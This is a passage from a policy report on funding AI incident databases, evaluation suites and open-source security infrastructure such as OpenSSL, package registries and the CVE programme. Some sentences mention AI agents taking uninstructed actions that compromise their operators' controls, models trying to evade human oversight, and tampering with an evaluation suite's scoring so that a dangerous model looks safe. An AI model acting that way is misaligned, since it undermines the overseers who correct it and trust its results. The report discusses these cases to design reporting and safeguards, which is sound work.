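McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, in which someone attacks or exploits an AI system. The CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, already provides a model, and companies generally accept that sharing such information benefits them too. The labs' conduct supports his view, since the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is not a general exchange of reports about harm to users. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, even for the matters it covers.

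A database limited to attacks would miss the visa applications, because nobody had attacked the model. US agencies have begun to fill this gap. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for "control incidents". Hoefer explains that in these incidents an AI agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The practices also cover near misses and set up channels for reporting to the three agencies. This fits McGregor's advice to begin with security institutions and broaden their work later, but the practices do not help someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

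Legal protection for people who report incidents would address the fear of lawsuits more directly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the EU's AI Act take an approach similar to European aviation's. Aviation rules there combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, require the removal of identifying details, and follow a "just culture" principle, which shields people from punishment for honest mistakes.

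Aviation's protections would need changes to work for AI labs. They mainly reassure individuals, such as pilots, whereas the AI Act's duty falls on companies that fear being sued. Removing names also hides little when only a few labs build the most capable models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough that each contains many reports, and acknowledges that this loses detail. For frontier labs, the categories might have to be so broad that engineers could learn little from them.

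A legislature could go further and bar plaintiffs from using a submitted report in court. The main objection is that people harmed by AI might lose their best evidence, since much of it is in the developer's files. A reasonable compromise would protect the analysis a company writes for the database but leave its logs and internal messages open to discovery. Victims could still prove their case, and a company would not weaken its legal position by explaining a failure.

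### Who must report and who pays to read the reports

Official schemes differ in how much information they can get from labs. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories, while laws in California and the EU require companies to report incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would create a voluntary system.

| Scheme | Who must report | Who sees the data | Who pays for handling |
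|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Anyone | The OECD, which member governments fund |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public gets anonymised summaries | The state |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | National and EU budgets |
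| H.R. 9333 (not yet law) | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | NIST would work out the disclosure rules | NIST or a research body it chooses, with no new money in the bill |

The OECD monitor uses software to collect news stories, so each story costs little, but it can't find what labs keep to themselves. The OECD's separate framework for reporting incidents may be more useful to database maintainers. According to McGregor, it prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to begin work on incident standards, which could make it easier for databases to exchange records.

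SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The visa applications would probably not have met this high threshold. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but a plaintiff can still demand the company's own copy. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. McGregor notes that both laws cover only the gravest cases, and that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale does not yet exist.

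*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that reporting systems work well when agencies have the staff and resources to review the reports. It suggested compulsory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, similar to the mixed system Dixon and Frase (2024) favoured in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. A legislature can create a duty to report without funding anyone to read either kind of report. One sign that reports are being reviewed is whether officials have published records of how they handled specific incidents since 2024, which is a criterion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

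H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would make NIST responsible for a national database of AI flaws. Under the committee's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a flaw need not have caused harm, so a company could report one without admitting that it had hurt anybody. This partly addresses McGregor's concern about liability, but the text doesn't legally protect those who report. For actual incidents, it only directs NIST to bring interested parties together to consider voluntary tracking and assess whether it would be useful and cost-effective.

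The bill has moved slowly. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House then recessed until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A similar bill from 2024 got no further than committee (Congress Docket, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2024).

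A rival proposal from Representative Nathaniel Moran would make reporting mandatory, PYMNTS reported. AI companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. The department would then have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. Meeting these deadlines would require staff who could assess reports as soon as they arrived.

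H.R. 9333 would also let NIST transfer its database to a university, a research institution or a group of them. The nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database might qualify, perhaps as part of such a group. But unless the work came with funding, the nonprofit would take on a national reporting system while still looking for sponsors to maintain its existing database.

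## Recognising underfunding early: open-source software since Heartbleed

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and reuse for free. Like the AI Incident Database, much of it depends on a few people and donated services. Its funding problems go back much further, and companies have given it emergency money several times after security disasters. Those cases show how long such money lasts and what it can buy.

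### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private keys and passwords remotely. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites estimates that the flaw exposed 24 to 55 percent of popular websites using this kind of encryption. At the time the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had almost 1,500 unanswered issues. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, for more than half a million lines of code.

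OpenSSL got most of its income from consulting at $250 an hour and only a small part from donations, according to an essay by Steve Marquess, who raised its money, that Zeus News reprinted. Its revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. Customers paid for features they wanted, but hardly ever for reviewing old code or managing releases. Marquess also had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, so the project was short of qualified people as well as money.

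After the news of Heartbleed broke, about 200 people donated in a week, mostly $5 or $10 each. The total was around $9,000, enough to pay for 36 hours at the project's consulting rate. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time staff, but it had only one.

Large companies responded within weeks. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pool their money. Each backer promised $100,000 a year for three years (O'Neill, *Facebook, Google pledge $3.9 million for open-source initiative*). Five more companies joined in May. Internet News (2014) put the new total at $5.4 million, which eWeek (2015) later updated to roughly $5.5 million. That is about $1.8 million a year to be shared among all the projects the initiative might support, only slightly more than the 300-task evaluation suite would cost in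 its first year.

These figures are all commitments, not payments, but it is easier to establish what OpenSSL received. OpenSSL (2023) recorded a security audit and two full-time posts for three years. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, and by the end of 2016 monthly code changes had tripled. Between 2014 and 2016 the project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. Walden found that most of the improvements lasted until at least 2019.

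The study can't separate the effect of the salaries from the effect of the publicity. Only one vulnerability report credits the audit the initiative paid for, while nine credit a Google testing service. The timing still suggests that paid staff mattered, because someone had to write policies, sort through the backlog and review contributions from hundreds of newcomers, most of whom contributed only once.

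The initiative itself ran short of money. Three years after it began, Nicko van Someren, who worked for it, said in Linux Pro Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* that it had more work than it could pay for. It had listed over 170 projects that might be at risk. One of its first grants (Linux Foundation, 2014) went to the Network Time Protocol project, whose software keeps computers' clocks in step. The initiative then funded a hostile offshoot of the project too, and renewed neither grant for 2017. Van Someren said it paid for some maintenance but preferred work with long-term value to "preserving the status quo". Many donors share that preference, which leaves routine upkeep unfunded.

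In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) replaced the initiative. Cloutier (2020), in *Open Source Security Foundation*, quotes OpenSSF's plan to rely on membership dues, with some targeted contributions, whereas the initiative had relied largely on grants.

OpenSSL had expected the rescue money to run out. It tried sponsorship, but the sums varied too much from year to year for it to hire anyone. Since 2020 its main income has come from support contracts, which companies buy to get technical help, fixes for old versions, or a certificate that some of their products need. In 2023 it had just over 70 contracts and eight full-time consultants. By February 2026 the project's commercial arm, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026), had 21 staff and took all its revenue from such contracts. A separate nonprofit, the OpenSSL Foundation (2024), still uses sponsors' gifts to pay staff.

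Support contracts suit a tool that customers struggle to use without an expert. The maintainers of an evaluation suite could sell help with running it, but the maintainers of an incident database that anyone can read without help have less to sell.

### Log4Shell and the pledges of 2022

Log4Shell, which became public in late 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record their activity. Fixing it took about 10 percent of a year's security effort across the industry, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026).

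In May 2022 the OpenSSF published a plan to improve open-source security for roughly $150 million. Dell and Ericsson were among the companies that endorsed it (OpenSSF, 2022). But Cybersecurity Dive reported that big technology companies pledged only a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the cost.

They then paid less than they had pledged. Aeva Black, who led open-source security for two years at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". No public total of the payments appears to exist, so the exact shortfall is unknown.

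The pledges were easy to abandon because they consisted of services, infrastructure and staff. Outsiders may never notice when a company reassigns an engineer, whereas a missed cash payment shows up in the recipient's accounts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months into the work, and Black says several companies then moved their open-source security developers to AI. Microsoft did not dispute Black's account but said it remained deeply involved. Amazon said it was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell.

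Government pressure also faded. Black thought that CISA's advocacy had helped open-source experts inside companies persuade their employers to keep their promises. The Trump administration's cuts removed most of the people doing that work, although CISA says it is still committed to the work. Black also said the government was not delivering $11 million that the Biden administration had promised in 2024.

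Alpha-Omega, a grant-making project linked to the OpenSSF, has lasted better. It began after Log4Shell with $5 million from Microsoft and Google, according to OpenSSF. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million. A funder who wants a company's pledge to survive a change in corporate priorities should therefore ask for cash, paid early into a fund the company doesn't control.

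The money has not reached all open-source organisations equally. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, took in $2.4 million. Funding for maintainers also cannot make users install a fix. Almost four years after the Log4j flaw was disclosed, 13 percent of Log4j downloads were still of the flawed version.

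### XZ Utils and the missing second maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools on almost every Linux computer. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a remote machine took half a second longer than it should, and traced the delay to XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (Seldo, 2026) describes how the backdoor got there. One unpaid person maintained the tools and had said publicly that he was struggling to keep up. Over two years, an attacker posing as a helpful contributor won his trust and gained control of the project.

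A donation to the maintainer might not have prevented this. He needed someone to share the work, and the attacker offered to do so. OpenSSL's unstaffed contracts also show that money can't immediately produce a qualified person whom the existing team trusts. A funder could do more by employing experienced engineers and lending them to overloaded projects, so that maintainers don't have to rely on strangers.

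Review rules also require enough people to carry them out. Since 2017, OpenSSL has required at least two approved developers to check every change. A project with one maintainer can't apply such a rule, and a project with two can't rely on it, because one of them may be an attacker.

The response to the XZ Utils backdoor depended more on relationships than on emergency grants. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, credited the agency's earlier work connecting government users with open-source developers, which let people reach one another quickly. This work has to be funded before a crisis because such contacts cannot be built during one.

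Evaluation suites are open to the same attack. Someone who gained control of a suite's scoring code could make a dangerous model look safe, and a change to a few borderline scores would be harder to notice than a slow login.

### Why package registries want to charge heavy users

Programmers and their automated tools download ready-made components from package registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java. Registry staff check new packages, remove malicious ones, restore lost accounts and respond to failures at any hour.

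In September 2025, eight organisations that run or support software registries published a joint warning, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They wrote that a few organisations bore most of the cost while most large commercial users paid nothing. Many companies' systems download the same components repeatedly instead of keeping a copy, because the extra downloads cost them nothing. The signatories said this was "not (yet) a crisis", which makes their warning unusual, since appeals for money in this field tend to follow disasters.

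The second letter, in May 2026, gave more detail on the costs. The registries expected to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or more than a billion an hour, and put the cost of servers and labour at millions of dollars a year. AI coding tools were driving up both downloads and new packages. PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025 and was adding nearly 900 a day in 2026, about two and a half times the previous year's rate.

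Open-source package registries cost little relative to how much they are used. If running them all cost $10 million a year, their 10 trillion annual downloads would cost $1 per million. But users don't have to pay, and the registries depend on donated servers and small teams.

OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that downloads grow by 30 to 50 percent a year while funding stays flat. At those rates, funding per download falls by 54 to 70 percent in three years.

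Charging heavy commercial users would make income grow with use and bring in cash, which donated servers do not. Packagist, the registry for PHP, spends most of its budget on staff. One company, which sells a private version of the service, covers more than half of the registry's expenses. In 2026 Packagist introduced sponsorships at €2,500, €5,000 and €8,000 a month, with a commitment of at least a year. Two sponsors at the top level would pay for roughly one experienced engineer. The registry stays free for individuals and small and medium companies.

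Registries can charge for their service, even though open-source developers usually can't charge for their code. Seldo, who worked at npm for five years, lists companies that tried to restrict free use of their code, including Elastic in 2021 and Redis in 2024. In each case others kept developing the last free version, and both companies later returned to open-source licences. Others can also copy a registry's files, but the copy doesn't come with the staff who remove malware at night. In the first section's terms, the code is a public good, while fast, reliable service can be a club good. Developers of AI safety tools could likewise release test code for free and charge for running the tests on secure machines.

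Setting the price is difficult. If a registry charges by download, a company can avoid the fee by keeping its own copies, which reduces traffic but not the registry's staff costs. Packagist therefore wants to move from sponsorship to subscriptions that cover engineering as well as servers. It says those who should pay include vendors that distribute parts of paid products through the registry, companies that run private copies, and AI companies that collect packages as training data. Seldo would go further and give part of the registries' income to the people who write the packages, who get nothing from a fee that only keeps the servers running.

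In May 2026 the registries formed a working group under the Linux Foundation. The group's aims include developing funding models and standard terms that each registry can adopt (Rust Foundation, 2026). Standard terms should make buying easier for a company that uses a dozen registries and would otherwise have to negotiate with each.

The companies responded in September 2026, when the OpenSSF's governing board declared that its members "intend to participate" in new funding models as enterprise customers. The signatories include GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype (Woollacott, 2026, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*). This promise is weaker than the one companies made after Log4Shell, which at least had a total that outsiders could check. GitHub, Microsoft and Sonatype already support registries of their own, so the better test of the pledge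 will be whether companies that have paid nothing so far sign contracts.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany's federal government pays for some open-source maintenance through the Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. The agency supports software that many other programs depend on, and a project doesn't have to suffer a disaster to qualify. For example, the agency funds two improvement projects at Packagist through the nonprofit PHP Foundation.

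Programmers everywhere benefit from this work, including those in countries that contribute nothing. Germany pays anyway, like lab A in the four-lab model.

Project funding pays maintainers for a defined improvement, but not for looking after the new code afterwards. Packagist still needs other income for support and emergency work. A public funder of evaluation suites could avoid this problem by including several years of maintenance funding in every grant for new tests.

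### AI labs as donors and as a source of work

AI labs have begun to give substantial sums. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million for open-source security, including $2.5 million from Amazon (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant mainly to help maintainers deal with a large number of security reports, many of them from AI tools.

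The total is 250 times the $50,000 that Arcadia Impact needed for Inspect Evals. But the labs build their own products on open-source software, and their tools create much of the new work, so the grant doesn't show that they would pay as readily for shared safety tests. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing.

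Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports early in 2026 because so many were AI-written nonsense. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that by October the reports were good but very numerous. Each takes hours or days to assess, few include a fix, and many describe a flaw that someone else has already reported.

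Other projects have had the same experience. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. At four hours each, the monthly work rose from 36 hours to 280, which is nearly two full-time jobs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same tools.

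Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers no longer owe every reporter a prompt reply, since they can run the same AI models themselves. The scarce skill is deciding which findings are real, and an unknown outsider can't help much with that. In *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, Caswell (2026), an executive director at OpenSSL, also sees a growing need for skilled people to act on the findings.

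Labs can reduce the burden on maintainers by sending patches with their reports. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI system had built 948 working attacks on the Linux kernel in a single run and written a patch for each flaw. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the run cost $1.2 million, almost a tenth of the March grant. Maintainers still have to check the patches. At one day per patch, this would take one engineer about four years and cost about $800,000 at the $200,000 salary assumed earlier. A lab planning such a search could therefore set aside about 70 cents for review for every dollar it spends on computing.

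Some grants now pay for review staff directly. The FreeBSD Foundation (2026), which supports another free operating system, received $250,000 for a security engineer who will help it prepare for AI-generated reports. The grant is separate from the foundation's core budget, which again depends on savings in 2026.

Maintainers of evaluation suites should expect a similar flood. After the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, Epoch AI had to decide which objections were right and fix the faulty problems. If a suite had no paid experts to do this, its scores would have remained in doubt.

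### A checklist of warning signs

A funder can turn these cases into questions for the maintainers of any shared tool.

| Warning sign | What to ask | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One maintainer | Who else could review and release an urgent repair this week? | XZ Utils |
| Donated hosting | How many donors provide it, and how much notice must each give before stopping? | Package registries |
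| Use growing faster than income | How many requests arrive per paid worker, compared with a year ago? | Package registries |
| Money only after a disaster | How much of next year's income is already under contract? | OpenSSL in 2014 |

The signs come from famous failures, which provide little evidence of how many healthy projects also show them. Each sign has at least one important exception.

Having a single maintainer is too common to be a warning sign by itself. Seldo cites a 2024 survey in which 60 percent of open-source maintainers were unpaid, and 61 percent of those worked alone. Very few of their projects have suffered an attack like the one on XZ Utils. Looking only for single maintainers would also miss larger projects such as OpenSSL, which had two main developers before Heartbleed, and the Linux kernel, which has many. A single maintainer is a more serious sign when many other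 systems depend on the tool and the maintainer has said the work is too much.

Let's Encrypt is an exception to the warning about donations. It gives websites free digital certificates for encrypted connections, and has issued over seven billion in ten years. The nonprofit behind it, ISRG (2025), reports that tens of thousands of people have donated since 2015, in addition to its corporate sponsors, so no single small donor can shut it down by leaving. Most registries depend on a handful of sponsors, and the AI Incident Database outgrew its free hosting in 2025. The number of donors and the notice they must give before leaving therefore matter more than whether the support is donated.

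Comparing use with income works best for services with running costs. The Rust Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the operator of crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, raised its income from $4.3 million to $5.1 million in a year, an increase of 19 percent. Downloads across registries grew much faster, by 30 to 50 percent. The same comparison would not have helped with XZ Utils, because its maintainer had no income from the project and each extra copy cost him nothing. For such projects, the number of requests per worker is a better measure. The number of known flaws is a poor measure because it rises when people start looking for them, as happened with OpenSSL, which reported about four vulnerabilities a year before Heartbleed and 30 a year in the three years from 2014.

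Some money does arrive without a disaster. Sentry, which sells error-detection software, raised its yearly budget for open-source maintainers and foundations from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*). The new budget is more than half of what all the backers of the Core Infrastructure Initiative together promised per year. OpenSSL outgrew its emergency funding, so a funder should look at a project's contracts for next year as well as its history. How safe those contracts are depends on the payer, as the CVE programme's funding scare showed in 2025.

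## Guarding against a single payer: the CVE and NVD vulnerability databases

In April 2025, users of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme learned that its funding might stop the next day. Since 1999 the programme has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to the CVE records. The US government pays for both, through different agencies. CVE nearly lost its funding, while the NVD kept its funding but fell behind on its work, and a funder has to plan for both problems.

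### How a flaw gets its number

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Windows and reports it to Microsoft. Microsoft is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own area. It gives the flaw a number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2024-43573, and publishes a short record of the problem and the affected products. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports more than 530 of these authorities, including software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, coordinates them and runs the central catalogue.

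The standards agency NIST then lists the record in the NVD. NIST analysts can add a severity score and a list of affected products, a step the agency calls enrichment. Companies use these details to decide which flaws to fix first.

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the number and writing the record | Mostly the numbering authorities | The authorities themselves |
| Running the catalogue | MITRE | The cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security |
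| Adding severity and product data | NIST | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |

US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 new CVE records in the six months to mid-September 2025, or 9.6 percent, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate path*. Companies, researchers and other governments supplied the rest at their own expense. But the hundreds of organisations sharing the work all relied on one contract, which paid for the CVE website and about a dozen analysts, so the programme still had a single point of failure.

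### The scare, hour by hour

On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the CVE Board, which advises the programme, that the contract for CVE and several related programmes would expire the next day. In the letter, which leaked, he warned that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security products and critical infrastructure. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but that nobody would add new records after 16 April. The Record reported that CISA at first acknowledged the lapse and said it was working to limit the effects.

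That evening CISA extended the contract by using an option in it. According to HSToday's *CISA Extends CVE Program Contract With MITRE for 11 Months, Avoiding Disruption*, the agency announced the extension only on Wednesday morning, so users spent the night preparing for a shutdown.

By 11 a.m. on Wednesday, several board members had announced the CVE Foundation, a new nonprofit that would take over the programme. Its website, less than a day old, held only the press release, which had no information on where the money would come from. A MITRE spokesperson told IT Brew (2025), "The CVE site will not be going down today." By 4.26 p.m. MITRE had confirmed that it had "incremental funding" to keep going. The extension lasted 11 months, until March 2026.

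A CISA official later blamed the brief delay in renewing the CVE contract on a broad review of the agency's contracts, which took place while the Trump administration was cutting CISA's budget and staff. People close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had previously been in doubt until the last minute. Nobody seems to have decided that CVE was not worth the money, so a payer can value a tool and still let its contract run out.

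The Record puts the contract's value at $57.8 million, and KrebsOnSecurity found a federal award of about $40 million for the previous year. Neither figure gives the annual cost of running the catalogue. The contract also covers related work, such as a list of common types of software weakness.

### What the new contract settled

As March 2026 approached, users expected another funding scare. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) said there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond it. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) then reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE also appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that CVE used to compete with other projects for leftover money, and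 that he understood CISA would now fund it before those projects.

The evidence for the protected line is thin, since it consists of unnamed sources and Allor's understanding. Such a line would keep CVE from losing money to other projects inside CISA, but it could not stop Congress from cutting the agency's whole budget. Tod Beardsley, another board member, wrote for the security company runZero (2026) in the summer that CISA still paid for CVE from year to year.

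Seeing the contract could settle some of these doubts, but even board members are not allowed to see it. One of them has asked repeatedly, and MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request was also still unanswered as of March 2026. A person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Users need to know the contract's end date and how much notice each side must give, and CISA and MITRE could publish both while keeping the price confidential.

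Outsiders can't easily judge the results either. Allor said that a programme claiming to serve the public good should disclose how it measures that good. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released its baseline measurements. Without them, outsiders can't check later whether the records have improved. Staff changes add to the uncertainty. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helped oversee CVE, was leaving for a new job in November.

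Once funding seemed secure, there was less pressure to create a new structure. Allor said of the Foundation's plans, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

### One accountable payer or several

CISA wants to keep control of the CVE program. Nick Andersen, its head of cybersecurity in September 2025, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the agency answers to the American people for protecting critical infrastructure, while private bodies put shareholders first. He also warned that a fragmented system would endanger lives. A CISA planning document described the conflict of interest more precisely, saying that disclosing a flaw benefits a software company's customers but may hurt its sales and reputation.

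Software companies already have a conflict of interest, because they write many of the records about their own products. Private funding could make it worse if the payments were badly designed. One reader of KrebsOnSecurity suggested charging companies for each CVE number, so that those with the most flaws would pay the most. Companies could then save money by leaving flaws unrecorded. A flat fee, or one based on revenue, would not create this incentive.

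The claim to accountability is weaker, partly because the contract is secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reports Moira Bergen, who leads cyber policy work for Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that the law authorises CISA to run CVE but doesn't specifically task it with doing so, and that this makes the agency harder to hold to account.

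The CVE Foundation wants a nonprofit with international coordination, open governance and funding from several public and private sources. Its founders said that board members had long worried about tying a global resource to one government. Some of them told The Record that the US government was only one of 470 contributors and did not set the programme's strategy. That figure counts participating organisations, but CISA is the only sponsor of the central office.

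Splitting a tool's funding among several payers makes a small shortfall more likely but a collapse much less likely. Suppose each payer has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year. With one payer, the tool has a 5 percent chance of losing all its funding that year. With five payers who contribute equally and decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 23 percent, but the chance of losing more than half the funding is about 0.1 percent.

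Having several payers helps less if they tend to leave at the same time, as several companies did after Log4Shell. A mix of governments, companies and charities is therefore safer than the same number of technology companies.

CISA and the Foundation agree on more than their statements suggest. CISA promised in its planning document to look for "potential mechanisms for diversified funding", and the Foundation replied that their goals were compatible. They disagree mainly over who should make the decisions.

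### Amendment 812

Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides tried to settle that question by law. Their Amendment 812 to the annual defence policy bill would put CISA formally in charge of CVE and require CISA and NIST to write a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and the NVD.

The amendment would let any money appropriated for CVE remain available until the programme spends it, whereas most federal money has to be used within a fixed period. Suppose Congress gave CVE $30 million for a year and the programme spent $25 million. It could keep the other $5 million as a reserve, enough for 2.4 months at the same rate. But the amendment would not supply any money itself, so if Congress appropriated nothing the following year, CVE would stop when the reserve ran out.

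CISA could also accept voluntary funds and services from abroad. This would allow new payers, but no government would have to contribute, and each could still wait for others to contribute first.

A new 15-seat board would set the programme's policies and priorities. Up to seven seats would be permanent, for CISA, NIST and the organisations at the top of the numbering system. The director of CISA would appoint the other members after considering recommendations from Congress, industry, universities and others, and could remove members only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. The current board has 24 seats, including three for liaisons. CISA holds three of the 24 and does not appoint any members.

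Under these rules, CISA would choose at least eight of the 15 board members and hold another seat itself, giving it a majority. Beardsley likes much of the plan, even though he might lose his own seat. He wants a board that can make the operator improve its website and data, which the current board can't do.

He also worries that open US control would drive other countries to create their own numbering systems, "re-Balkanizing" a field that took more than 25 years to unite. But he notes that other countries work happily with American agencies such as NASA. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a source told CSO Online that some Europeans already dislike sending technical data to a system that the US government funds. Under the amendment, their governments would be asked for money while a US official would appoint most of the board.

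CISA's Cerkovnik told a conference in August 2026 that legal recognition would help the programme, but that detailed rules could stop it from adapting. She gave the example of a pilot that will let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find. The programme may need AI experts among its leaders, and a law that fixed who could serve might keep them out. In January the CVE Board had been uneasy about similar draft legislation, and members believed nobody had consulted the programme about it.

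As of December 2026, Amendment 812 is still only a proposal. According to runZero, the House was due to consider it in June, but on 30 June members rejected the terms of debate for the whole defence bill. Government Executive reported that when the bill returned in July, the House Rules Committee did not select the amendment, so it never got a floor vote. The House then passed the bill 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate's version did not mention CVE when runZero described it in the summer.

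Negotiators could still add the text when they combine the two bills. In November, industry groups were also asking Congress to use the defence bill to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Those protections otherwise run out on 11 December. Amendment 812 will be harder to add because neither chamber has voted for it. Like the AI flaw-reporting bill H.R. 9333, it will lapse when this Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

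### How the NVD fell behind

The NVD had no comparable scare, but a backlog of unenriched records built up from early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but couldn't keep up with submissions.

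On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now gives priority to flaws that could do widespread damage, such as those in critical software. The others still appear in the NVD, labelled as lowest priority. NIST moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST had always dealt with those first.

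Before the change, NIST also gave every flaw its own severity score, even when the numbering authority had already supplied one. It no longer does so routinely. The numbering authority is often the company that made the product, so a company that wants to play down a flaw now faces one less check. Users can ask NIST to score or enrich a particular record, but NIST promises to enrich low-priority ones only as resources allow.

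AI is making the shortage worse by speeding up the search for flaws. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVE records by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. If NIST enriched 42,000 records again, it would cover 44 percent of the forecast total. Even if its output rose by another 45 percent, about 35,000 records would not be enriched.

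A fixed budget can therefore amount to a large cut. The CVE programme expected just over 45,000 records in 2025, so the same money would pay for less than half as much work per record in 2026. Funders can guard against this by linking part of their payment to the number of submissions. For an incident database, that part would cover editing and labelling but not code upkeep, which doesn't grow with that number.

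A maintainer should also decide in advance what to drop if money runs short. NIST introduced its new rules about two years after its backlog began. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the NVD (Edwards, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*, 2026). An incident database could publish its priorities now, for example by promising to record every serious injury within a week and leaving detailed labels until later.

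### What rival databases cost

The 2025 scare encouraged others to build alternatives. The Stack reported at the time that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre had launched GCVE, a decentralised system for identifying flaws. In May 2025 the EU launched the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, operates.

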